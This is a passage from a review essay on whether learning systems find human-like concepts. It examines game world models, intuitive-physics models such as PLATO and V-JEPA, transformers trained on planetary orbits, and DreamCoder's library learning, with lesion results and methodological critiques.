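More accurate prediction didn't always lead to better play. In the main comparison, Mind-Studio's eight-frame predictions were right 48.7% of the time and PoE-World's 0.3%, but planners using either one reached five of eight subgoals. (PoE-World's own planner was too slow to include.) *Code to Control* (2026) uses no world model and instead has a language model write a program that plays the game directly. Its Pong program aims the paddle at where the ball will be five ticks later. In a comparison where both systems had OCAtari's objects, it scored +18 and PoE-World scored −17.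 A high score is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned a game's rules.

Some recent systems don't need an object routine. According to another survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Code World Models, by Lehrach and colleagues, turns a game's written rules into a Python simulator, so the objects still come from people, through the rulebook. The coding agent in Rodionov (2026), *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, gets neither a rulebook nor an object list. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and receives each frame as a grid of text characters. The agent chooses how to describe the state, writes the rules in Python and checks that they reproduce everything it has seen. The controlling program repeatedly prompts it to simplify the code, as a rough substitute for preferring short descriptions.

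With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58% on a scale that compares its number of actions with people's. With GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and scored 41%. Rodionov removed the names of the games and the benchmark from the agent's files, so it couldn't easily rely on having read about them. This is the best evidence here that a system can find usable objects without a hand-made list. However, a grid of characters is much easier to divide into objects than a camera image, and a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about objects. Rodionov didn't test the agent with an object list, so it's unknown how one would affect accuracy. It's also unclear how much the world model helped. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that a capable agent might do as well with written notes and small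 throwaway programs.

### From video to a symbolic grid

*Finite Automata Extraction* (Goel, Guzdial and Sarkar, 2025) learns the objects from gameplay video. A neural network finds a small set of sprites, the little images that make up the game's picture, by trying to rebuild each frame from them. It then converts each frame into a grid with one sprite per cell. A search then finds a short Retro Coder program for each sprite. Retro Coder is a hand-made language with conditions like "is next to" and actions like "follow" and "change into".

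People still reduced Pac-Man to an 8-by-8 map with one ghost, supplied the background image, set the number of sprites and chose which sprites should get programs. Even so, the network missed the ordinary pellets because they were too small. Of the four programs it learned for Pac-Man, Goel and colleagues count two as correct. One of these makes the ghost follow Pac-Man and turn blue when he eats a power pellet. The two incorrect programs failed mainly because their sprites behave partly at random, which Retro Coder can't express, but also because those sprites appeared less often in the video.

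The mistakes in River Raid, a shooting game, show more directly what goes wrong when nobody supplies the objects. A fuel can was larger than one cell, so it took up two cells in some frames and three in others, and the search couldn't learn how it moved. A sprite halfway between two cells could appear in the grid twice, and the search sometimes learned false rules from the duplicate.

The researchers didn't run the same search with a correct object list, so nobody knows how many more programs it would have got right. Their measure of prediction error can't show this either, because the older system Game Engine Learning had a lower error on new Pac-Man video (6.91, against 7.06 for theirs) by predicting that each frame would be identical to the last.

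## Intuitive physics: models given forces and models trained on video

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people predict what objects will do, such as whether a stack of dishes will topple, by running a rough version of a physics engine in their heads. A physics engine is software that game developers use to work out how objects fall, slide and collide. It applies simple mechanical rules over and over, a fraction of a second at a time.

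Their model uses an off-the-shelf engine for rigid bodies. Each block has a shape, a position and a mass, and the engine supplies gravity, friction and the effects of collisions. The model learns none of this. It starts from the blocks' true positions rather than a picture, with random errors added to represent imprecise eyesight. The researchers fitted two amounts of noise to people's judgments. The error in a block's position is typically about 20% of its shorter side, and each simulation also allows for a small outside force, about as strong as a light tap.

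### Will this tower fall?

Suppose a block one unit wide hangs over the edge of a table by 0.45 units. Its centre is 0.05 units inside the edge, so the block stays put. If the model shifts it at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 units, the centre ends up past the edge and the block falls in 40% of simulations. If all nine joints in a tower of ten blocks were this precarious and gave way independently, the tower would fall in 99% of simulations, even though the real one stands.

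In Battaglia and colleagues' first experiment, 13 people rated how likely 60 towers were to fall. One tower was delicately balanced and would stay up, but people judged it to be one of the least stable, as the model predicted. Across all the towers, people's average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the model's predictions. When the researchers set the noise to zero, so that the engine calculated what would really happen, the correlation was only 0.64.

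This lesion removes the noise but keeps the physics. It is good evidence that people make the errors expected of an engine with imprecise input, but it doesn't test whether they think in terms of mass or friction. All the blocks in this experiment were identical, so mass couldn't have made a difference. Later experiments varied the masses, required other predictions about the same towers and used more complex scenes. Battaglia and colleagues changed the fitted settings only where a new task required it, and they report that the same model fits all five experiments. That is better evidence for an engine than any single correlation, because a shortcut that works for falling towers may not work for other questions.

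People gave quite different ratings to two towers of the same height, so height alone can't explain their judgments. *Intuitive physics judgments guided by probabilistic dynamics model*, an abstract on the tower research, reports that several rules of thumb fitted people's judgments substantially worse than simulation did. However, Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019) report in *Human Stability Judgments are Mimicked by Deep Nets* that neural networks mimic people's stability judgments without being trained to judge stability. If so, the tower task alone can't establish that people run a physics engine.

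*Life and Understanding* asks what the model's success would reveal about the brain, given that the engine comes with a ready-made library of equations and algorithms. The choice of library also depends on the material. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* describes an engine that treats a liquid as a collection of particles. This is sensible physics, but the modeler decides in advance what kinds of things a scene contains.

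### Where people depart from simulation

If people estimate probabilities by counting simulations, they shouldn't judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. For example, if a ball hits a wall in 60 of 100 simulations, it can't hit the wall and also knock over a cup in more than 60. But in *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) found that people consistently make this error, known as the conjunction fallacy. They showed people videos of physical scenarios and asked how probable it was that one event would happen, or that two would both happen. The first experiment had 60 participants, and a second with 180 ruled out several other explanations.

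*A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the error in some new set-ups but not in others. The counting argument also assumes that both answers come from the same complete simulations. If people simulate only the objects that a question mentions, they might run different simulations for the two questions, and their answers could then be inconsistent. This could reconcile the error with simulation in general, but not with the 2013 model, which simulates every block.

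In *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues argue that any simulation theory needs three commitments, and that these make the theory less plausible. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites recent experiments in which people relied on a quick, fairly inflexible link between what they saw and what they did, and calls the debate open.

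Even if people have a physics engine, they may not be able to reason with its terms. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* points out that people stack dishes in elaborate arrangements but have trouble explaining how gravity works in basic situations. The engine's gravity could correctly describe how people stack dishes without being the concept they use when they talk about falling.

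### PLATO: objects supplied, motion learned

Battaglia and colleagues gave their model both the objects and the laws of motion. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) supplied only the objects to PLATO, the neural network in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*. PLATO learns how objects move from videos, but it is given the exact outline of every object in every frame, matched to the same object in the next frame. It compresses each object's appearance into 16 numbers and learns to predict those numbers in the next frame from the objects' past and their interactions.

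The test came from research on infants. By two and a half months, infants look longer when an object disappears behind one pillar and emerges from behind another without crossing the gap than when it moves continuously. A network's "surprise" is its prediction error, the difference between what it predicted and what the video showed. PLATO passes a test if its surprise is greater for the impossible videos than for the possible ones, so guessing would score 50%.

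The researchers made the impossible videos by rearranging frames from possible ones, so that both kinds contained the same frames and even the same pairs of neighbouring frames. No single odd-looking moment could give the answer away. They also trained a version that has one code for the whole scene, as long as PLATO's object codes put together:

| | PLATO | One code for the whole scene |
|---|---|---|
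| Objects follow continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects obey inertia | 73% | 69% |
| Solid objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Objects still exist when hidden | 68% | 51% |
| Properties such as shape don't change | 66% | 49% |

The version without separate objects scored very differently from one training run to the next, and was reliably above chance only on continuity. PLATO needed just 28 hours of video to do well. It also passed 76.5% to 97% of tests from another group's dataset, which included unfamiliar objects such as rabbits and bowling pins. Before training, PLATO showed no surprise at impossible events, so representing objects separately wasn't enough without learning.

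This lesion is more informative than those for BPL and EMPA because it removed part of the hand-made ontology and still left a model that could run. But it probably overstates how much objects matter in general. Piloto and colleagues mention a considerably smaller gap in earlier trials because the training videos resembled the tests, which suggests that objects helped mostly with transfer to new events. They also acknowledge that the outlines and identities were "privileged information" and point to methods that could learn both from video. They didn't test PLATO with those methods, so it's unclear whether it would work despite errors like the duplicated sprites that led to false rules in River Raid.

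### V-JEPA: no objects supplied

V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, trains on videos with parts hidden and isn't given outlines. One network, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers, and another predicts the numbers for the hidden parts rather than the missing pixels. Because the two networks train together, the encoder can leave out detail that is impossible to predict and keep what helps with prediction.

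*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA on pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. The model's surprise was the distance between the encoder output it predicted for the next frames and the actual output. This measure identified the impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A pixel-prediction model and two multimodal language models from 2024 did only slightly better than untrained networks. However, because the language models output only text, the researchers tested them differently, by asking them which video was impossible.

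The results for a smaller version of V-JEPA, compared with untrained networks of the same design, show what it had and hadn't learned:

| What the impossible video violates | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist (IntPhys) | 86% | 51% |
| Hidden objects still exist (InfLevel) | 72% | 53% |
| Objects need support (GRASP) | 98% | 58% |
| Gravity (GRASP) | 75% | 55% |
| Inertia (GRASP) | 62% | 54% |
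| Gravity (InfLevel) | no reliable gain | |
| Solidity (GRASP and InfLevel) | no reliable gain | |
| Collisions and constant colour (GRASP) | no reliable gain | |

(Some untrained networks score above 50% because the videos contain slight visual biases.)

Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding intuitive physics doesn't require hardwired "core knowledge", the innate systems for objects and space that some psychologists attribute to infants. Their results show that a network can pass several of these tests without hand-made objects, but are less informative about how much experience it needs. One version scored over 70% on every IntPhys property with only 128 hours of unique video, but it went through that video about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of viewing.

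The kind of training video also mattered. V-JEPA scored almost at chance when trained only on short clips of actions like throwing something, and did best when trained on tutorial videos on subjects such as cooking. People film tutorials to show clearly what is happening to the objects, so the videos may have passed some human selection on to the model. The tutorial collection was also by far the largest. For each property, the researchers set how much of each video V-JEPA could use to whatever gave the best score. They did the same for the other models, which keeps the comparison fair but makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

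On the IntPhys test set, V-JEPA did at least as well as people on every property. Both did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen, and on those events the model's performance correlated well with people's. IntPhys 2, a later and harder test, uses complex synthetic environments. The title of an opinion paper that cites it, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), conflicts fairly directly with the title of Garrido and colleagues' paper.

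### What surprise can't show

Very different models can match human behaviour by showing surprise at the right moment. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. One model might represent the ball with a position and a speed that persist behind the screen. Another might have learned only that when a round patch vanishes at a screen's left edge, a similar patch usually appears at the right edge half a second later. Both models' surprise would peak at the same frame. They would differ if the ball could stop behind the screen, or if two balls went in and only one came out.

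The scores also count any difference in surprise, however small, as a pass. PLATO's average surprise was about 9% greater for an object that jumped across a gap than for one that moved normally, but only about 1.4% greater for an object that changed its shape or another property.

To show that V-JEPA represents the ball, researchers would have to find something inside the network that persists while the ball is hidden. They could then alter it and check that the predictions change as they would for a ball in a different place. V-JEPA's poor results on solidity and collisions are a reason to doubt that it represents the ball, because a model that represented balls as solid bodies should do well on both. Garrido and colleagues suggest other explanations for these results, such as the rarity of interactions between objects in the training videos and the model's memory of only three or four seconds.

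### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

It's hard to specify the right internal terms for natural video, but for planets they are known from physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each was a list of positions for a sun and up to ten planets at regular time intervals, so people had already put the Sun in the data, as they had with BACON.

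The transformer learned to predict the next position almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun from their masses and the distance $r$ between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

To test whether the transformer had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues examined how it handled new tasks after a little extra training, called fine-tuning. They created 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of a planet's true state, meaning its relative position, its relative velocity and the masses. A network that already represented the state should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. The transformer often gave different answers for similar states, and it often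 gave similar answers for different states.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, its predictions for the rest were poor. After a larger round of fine-tuning on thousands of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the transformer's predictions:

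| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\times\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Three of these formulas don't include the distance, and none includes both masses. The network probably doesn't store these formulas as laws. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it finds even if the numbers follow no law, so five unrelated formulas mainly show that the predictions don't follow any simple law. The method itself works, since it recovered Newton's law in all five samples when applied to a basic lookup program that used the true states.

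Part of this test would have been hard for any model, because the force on a planet depends on its mass, which can't be worked out from its path. In these simulations the planets don't affect each other and the sun barely moves, so a planet's path doesn't depend on its own mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do reveal the masses. This time the formula was $m_1/e^r$, which at least weakens with distance. But increasing the distance from 5 to 10 reduces it about 150-fold, compared with fourfold under Newton's law.

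In a smaller experiment, they gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor, although Newton's law presumably appears many times in the training text of all three.

The transformer could predict orbits without forces because a planet that isn't affected by other planets moves in an ellipse, and a model can continue an ellipse without representing what causes it. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed a legal move. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. Such networks do learn something about the board, though.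 After fine-tuning, a transformer trained on games identified which colour had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that hadn't been trained on games.

### Which choices bring force back

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more alike to the network than bins at opposite ends of the axis, so it had to learn the layout of space from the data. Liu and colleagues could recover positions from the trained transformer's internal numbers only roughly ($R^2$ of 0.86), and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the network couldn't calculate the distances it needed to calculate gravity.

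More data helps, but slowly. In a simpler simulation, doubling the number of bins made the network need about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Vafa and colleagues had tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up from step to step, often sending the planet into the sun or off to infinity. Adding noise to the positions during training made the network much better at recovering from its errors, and ordinary numbers then worked better than bins at every amount of data they tested.

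The network still preferred ellipses to forces until they limited how far back it could look. They measured what it represented with linear probes, which test how well a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers reproduces some quantity:

| Positions available | Fit for force ($R^2$) | Fit for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

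Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + \vec{a}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it continued in a straight line at the same speed. The last term corrects for the acceleration $\vec{a}$, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only the two most recent positions can predict the next one by calculating this correction.

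This is good evidence that transformers can represent something like force, but weaker evidence that they would discover it unaided. Liu and colleagues chose a limit of two because they already knew that Newton's law needs only the current and previous positions. They describe this as a simple, general assumption, and it is much less than a physics engine. Lemos and colleagues supplied more in an earlier network, which recovered the law of gravity from orbits but had Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

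The probe result is also easier to achieve than it looks. The equation above makes the acceleration nearly a weighted sum of three positions, and a network that accurately predicts the third position from the other two has all three at some point in its computation. Every simulation had a single planet and a sun of the same strength, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, which don't test whether a network uses the force in a new task, as Vafa and colleagues' test does. They acknowledge that their network doesn't output Newton's equations and that a probe can find only what researchers already know to look for.

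Ellipses, like forces, are a human concept, and a person could understand a model built on either. But Liu and colleagues expect only the force-based version to cope with situations unlike its training data, though they didn't test this. On the orbits they tested, the versions that used a longer history made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore favor ellipses over forces.

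## DreamCoder: growing a language from a small base

DreamCoder adds new terms to its own language as code, so people can inspect them directly, without the probes Liu and colleagues needed to find a representation of force in their transformer. This makes DreamCoder a good test of whether a learner that starts with a few simple terms will arrive at terms people use.

Ellis and colleagues usually train DreamCoder on 100 to 200 tasks from one domain, such as editing text or drawing figures. In a typical task, it gets a few pairs of inputs and outputs, such as unsorted lists and their sorted versions, and has to write a program that turns each input into its output. It works through the tasks in cycles, each with one "wake" phase and two "sleep" phases.

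### Solving, compressing and practising

In the wake phase, DreamCoder searches for a program that solves each task. If $x$ is a task, $\rho$ a program and $L$ the current language (the "library"), it looks for

$$\rho_x = \arg\max_{\rho}\; P[x \mid \rho]\; P[\rho \mid L]$$

This is Bayes' rule again, with the likelihood first and the prior second. Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021) spell out the prior in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*. Every function in the library has a probability, and a program's prior is the product of the probabilities of the functions it calls.

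The first sleep phase, called abstraction, changes the library to suit the solutions:

$$L = \arg\max_{L}\; P[L] \prod_{x} \; \max_{\rho' \text{ a rewriting of } \rho_x} P[x \mid \rho']\; P[\rho' \mid L]$$

$P[L]$ is lower for larger libraries. DreamCoder minimizes the total length, in bits, of the library and all the solutions written in it. It considers rewritten versions of each solution because two programs can share an idea without sharing any text. For example, one program may double every number in a list while another subtracts 1 from every number. There are about $10^{14}$ ways to rewrite them, and DreamCoder can represent these within minutes using a compact data structure. The programs share `map`, a standard function that applies an operation to every item in a list.

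In the second sleep phase, called dreaming, DreamCoder trains a neural network to guess which programs are likely to solve a given task:

$$Q(\rho \mid x) \approx P[\rho \mid x, L]$$

Half of DreamCoder's practice tasks are ones it has already solved. For the other half, it combines functions from the library at random, runs the resulting program to create a new task, and searches for the most probable solution. As the library improves, these invented tasks become more like real ones.

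Sorting shows how the phases work together. DreamCoder first learned a function that filters a list, used it to build one that finds the largest number, and used that to build one that finds the $n$th largest. After six cycles, it could sort a list with a five-call program that takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. In the starting language, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need over $10^{72}$ years to find it. With the library and the network, DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes.

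In lesion experiments, the researchers removed either the library learning or the network. They also tested an alternative that stored whole solutions as new functions without looking for shared parts. The full system solved the most new tasks in every domain. In drawing and block-tower building, it solved nearly all of them, while no alternative solved more than 60%.

DreamCoder's result in a text-editing competition is more relevant to hand-made primitives, because the organizers had supplied a different set for each problem. DreamCoder instead learned one library for all the problems, starting from general list operations. It solved 3.7% of the problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards. With the competition's longer time limit, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best competitor. One learned library therefore replaced many hand-made sets of primitives with no loss of performance.

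### When is a fragment worth naming?

The number game provides a small example of compression. In the eight-function language without "is a power of", each call takes 3 bits, and the learner needs six calls, or 18 bits, to write the operation. If the learner adds the operation to the library as a named function, it writes those 18 bits once, and each use then takes a single call. But the language now has nine functions, so every call in every program takes $\log_2 9$ = 3.17 bits instead of 3.

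If the learner has solved 20 tasks, each with a program of ten calls, these are the total lengths:

| Tasks that use the fragment | Bits without naming it | Bits after naming it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 600 | 636 |
| 3 of 20 | 600 | 604 |
| 4 of 20 | 600 | 589 |
| 10 of 20 | 600 | 493 |

Naming the fragment is worthwhile if at least four tasks use it. With 100 tasks, at least 12 would have to use it, because the extra function makes all the other programs slightly longer. (DreamCoder learns a probability for each function, so a rarely used one would cost the other programs less than this.)

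Once the function is in the library, "powers of two" is as short as "even numbers", and the learner gives the same answer people do for 16, 8, 2 and 64. With three relevant tasks instead of four, it would still answer "even numbers".

The shortest description isn't always the one a person would choose. Wong and colleagues give the example of a program that draws a large hexagon. Compression may turn it into a function for polygons with any number of sides, each 3 units long. A programmer would probably make the length adjustable too, but specifying it at every use takes extra bits. Wong and colleagues therefore added human descriptions such as "large six gon" to the training tasks, assuming that a useful function often corresponds to a word or part of a word. The descriptions improved the learned libraries in three domains, and the benefit remained when new tasks came without them. But people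 also supplied some of the concepts through the words they used.

### Two runs from minimal languages

In most of their experiments, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder some basic tools for the domain. For drawing, it started with a pen, loops, and arithmetic on angles and distances, and learned routines for polygons, circles and spirals, which were the kinds of figure in its training images. In two further experiments, they tried to remove as much domain knowledge as they could:

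| | Physical laws | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Starting language | `map`, `fold`, a few similar list operations, arithmetic | Basic operations from the 1959 version of Lisp, plus recursion |
| Tasks | 60 laws and identities from exam cheat sheets | 20 introductory exercises |
| Learned terms | Vector operations, an inverse-square pattern | `fold`, `unfold`, `map` and others |
| Result | 93% solved after 8 cycles | All solved in about five days on 64 CPUs |

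The cheat sheets covered physics for AP courses, which are taught in American high schools, and for the MCAT, the medical-school entrance exam. For each law, DreamCoder received numerical examples that obeyed it, with vectors written as lists of numbers. It first learned to add vectors, compute their lengths and take inner products. An inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists, so [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6] give 4 + 10 + 18 = 32. None of these operations was in the starting language, but each is a short combination of list operations and arithmetic.

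DreamCoder then used these terms to build larger ones, including a pattern that multiplies two quantities and divides by the square of a distance. This pattern helped it learn both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law, which gives the force between electric charges:

$$F = \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} \qquad\qquad F = \frac{q_1 q_2}{r^2}$$

The formulas normally contain two different constants, but Ellis and colleagues used Planck units, in which both equal 1. This made the resemblance between the laws easier to find.

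The programming run went further back, because it removed `map` and `fold` as well. The starting language could take the first item of a list, take the rest, put an item in front, test whether a list is empty, and do simple arithmetic. It also had the Y combinator, a device that lets a function call itself. DreamCoder first reinvented `fold`, which goes through a list and combines its items into one result. In simplified notation:

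```
fold(list, start, combine):
    if list is empty:  start
    otherwise:         combine(first(list), fold(rest(list), start, combine))

length(list)  = fold, starting from 0 and adding 1 for each item
map(f, list)  = fold, starting from an empty list and putting f(item) in front
```

It then reinvented `unfold`, which does the opposite and builds a list, such as the whole numbers from 3 to 8, from a starting value. It defined all its other library functions in terms of these two. Specialists in functional programming, a style that builds programs by combining functions, had already worked out that `fold` and `unfold` are the most basic operations on data of this kind.

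This is the best evidence so far that a learner can arrive at terms people use without starting with them. The match is conceptual and not just behavioural, since we can read the library and find `fold` in it. Reading it takes some expertise because DreamCoder doesn't name its functions. According to *VeriBase* (2026), a later system called LILO adds automatic documentation to make its libraries easier to interpret.

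### How much did the tasks supply?

The physics result depends heavily on the cheat sheets. Over several centuries, physicists chose quantities such as force and charge partly because they made the laws simple, and the people who wrote the sheets then selected the most useful equations. Many of those equations are naturally written with vectors, so their recurring fragments are vector operations. By compressing the equations, DreamCoder recovered a vocabulary that people had already developed to state physics compactly.

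The data also came with the quantities already separated and measured, as in BACON's columns. To learn Newton's law, DreamCoder needed examples that included masses and the resulting force, so people had already decided which quantities to relate. Vafa and colleagues' transformer trained only on positions before fine-tuning, and it didn't arrive at the law.

One could test the influence of the tasks by giving DreamCoder 60 equations about contrived quantities, such as an object's mass plus twice its charge. If the equations repeatedly used the same odd combinations, compression should add those to the library as readily as it added inner products. DreamCoder's objective favours quantities that people find natural only to the extent that they shorten the programs that solve the given tasks.

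The programming result is harder to explain this way. The 20 exercises resemble those in introductory computer-science courses, which teach many of the idioms DreamCoder rediscovered, so the selection of tasks probably helped. But `fold` also follows from the structure of a list. Any learner that has to process a first item and then the rest will keep writing the same loop, whether or not it resembles a human mind. It's reasonable to expect different learners to arrive at similar terms when the material has such a clear structure.

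However, people chose that structure when they designed Lisp, and both runs represent data as lists. A run that started with numbered memory cells instead would show whether DreamCoder still learns something like `fold`. Programmers and physicists also use the learned terms after years of training. Neither run compared DreamCoder with ordinary people or tested whether the same tasks are hard for both.

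### Should a learner start from scratch?

Ellis and colleagues write that learning so much from so little is "unlikely to be our best route to AI", partly because it takes so much computing. Five days on 64 processors is nearly a year of computing time for 20 beginner-level exercises. In the other domains, where DreamCoder had a richer starting language, training typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

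Ellis and colleagues recommend building in whatever is useful across many domains and learning specialized terms from there. DreamCoder's usual starting language has loops, functions that take other functions as input, and types, which specify what kind of data a function accepts. Future systems might start with a physics engine or the standard library of a modern programming language. Ellis and colleagues also point out that children start with core knowledge, and they strongly endorse giving machines similar starting concepts if people are to understand what the machines learn.

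The argument about computation may weaken as computing gets cheaper, although the computation a search needs grows very quickly with the length of the programs. The argument about understanding would still hold. If people want to read what a system has learned, starting it with human concepts is a sensible precaution, but the designers will then be partly responsible for any later overlap with human concepts.

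### Are learned functions actually reused?

Library learning is useful only if the learner reuses the functions it learns. Several recent systems have a language model write the library, and *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) checked how often two of them reused their learned functions in mathematics.

LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and saves lemmas, small proven results that might help with other problems. It learned over 20,000 lemmas. It had access to 1,233 of them when it wrote its successful proofs, and only one of those appeared word for word in two proofs. TroVE writes Python programs to answer maths questions. In 3,201 questions, it successfully reused its own functions three times, once to test for a perfect square and twice to test for a prime.

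The researchers then prevented reuse altogether. LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer problem when it couldn't share lemmas between problems, though this test had 12 problems. TroVE did better without reuse in three of the four subjects tested, significantly so in two. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest that the reported gains came from repeated attempts, which let LEGO-Prover correct earlier errors and TroVE choose among several answers by vote.

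LEGO-Prover might still have used old lemmas as templates for new ones. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a second paper by the same researchers, tested this by measuring how much of each lemma reappeared in the proofs, allowing for edits. Lemmas the system had seen were no more likely to reappear in two different proofs than lemmas it had saved but not seen. LEGO-Prover also used 6 to 14 times as much computation per attempt as a simpler method without a library. With o3-mini as the language model and the same number of attempts for both methods, LEGO-Prover solved 28% of the problems and the simpler method solved 19%. When both had the same computing budget, LEGO-Prover solved 15%.

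Neither paper tested DreamCoder, and the criticism applies to it only in part. DreamCoder keeps a function only if it shortens the solutions by more than it lengthens the library, so it would normally reject a function that appears in only one solution. LEGO-Prover and TroVE have no such requirement. A language model can also already write code to test for a prime, so it gains little by saving that code.

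The papers show that reuse depends on the tasks. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined TroVE's questions and tentatively concluded that they were too diverse for much reuse, and that standard Python libraries already covered most of the shared steps. DreamCoder's tasks come from narrow, repetitive domains, so its results don't show how much reuse there would be in a less carefully selected set.

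Language models also have trouble deciding how general a new term should be. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) describes TheoryCoder-2, in which a language model writes the abstract actions and conditions that people wrote by hand for an earlier version. Its prompt still contains a few hand-written examples. They come from unrelated environments, but the paper calls them crucial for getting terms that are neither too specific nor too broad.

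### Do people compress the same way?

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tested whether DreamCoder's library contains anything like human expectations in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*. They first collected 4-by-4 boards of red and white tiles that reflect what people consider a simple pattern. One person guessed the colour of a hidden tile, assuming that a very simple rule had generated the board, and the next person received the completed board with another tile hidden. After many rounds, patterns that people expect became common. They also had a neural network generate boards with similar statistics.

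In the game played on these boards, the player uncovers tiles and tries to find all the red ones while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the boards that came from people, but a neural network trained on those boards did better on the machine-generated ones. Kumar and colleagues then trained networks to play the game and, at the same time, predict DreamCoder's internal summary of each board. Networks trained with summaries from a version of DreamCoder that had learned a library did better on the human boards, as people had. For networks trained with summaries from a version limited to its starting language, the difference was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant ($p$ = 0.11).

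People's written descriptions provide further support. Boards that people could describe briefly, for example as a "U shape", also had short programs when DreamCoder could use its library. Without the library, description length and program length were not significantly correlated.

This lesion separates the learned terms from the starting language and suggests that the learned terms account for much of the match. But DreamCoder learned its library from the human boards, so human expectations could reach the networks through the training data. The starting language was also hand-made, with commands to move, turn, and raise or lower a pen. Kumar and colleagues call having to invent such a language for each domain an important limitation. A useful test would be to learn a second library from the machine-generated boards and see whether networks trained with it lose the human pattern.

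DreamCoder compresses tasks it has already solved, while people may also think about which tasks are likely to come next. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues studied this in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026), using a game in which people build patterns on a 10-by-10 grid. Players start with six shapes and seven operations, such as adding two patterns or reflecting one, and can save anything they make as a "helper" for later patterns. Two groups of 30 people took part, with 26 remaining in one and 25 in the other after exclusions.

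In the first experiment, each new pattern extended an earlier one, so it made sense to save past solutions. In the second, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part. Suppose that part is a diagonal cross, which takes four steps to write as a program. The first pattern adds a vertical line, bringing the whole solution to six steps. The researchers score a helper by multiplying its size by the number of solutions that contain it. After one pattern, the whole solution scores 6 and the cross scores 4, so a learner that considers only past patterns and can save just one helper will save the whole solution. After all four patterns, the cross scores 16, while the first solution still scores 6.

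In the first experiment, the helpers people saved and those chosen by a DreamCoder-style model were both nearly as good as the best choices in hindsight. In the second, people's helpers remained close to the best choices and consistently beat the model's. They also beat those of GPT-5.2, which wrote its own helpers in Python. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people work out how the tasks are generated and save what will be useful later.

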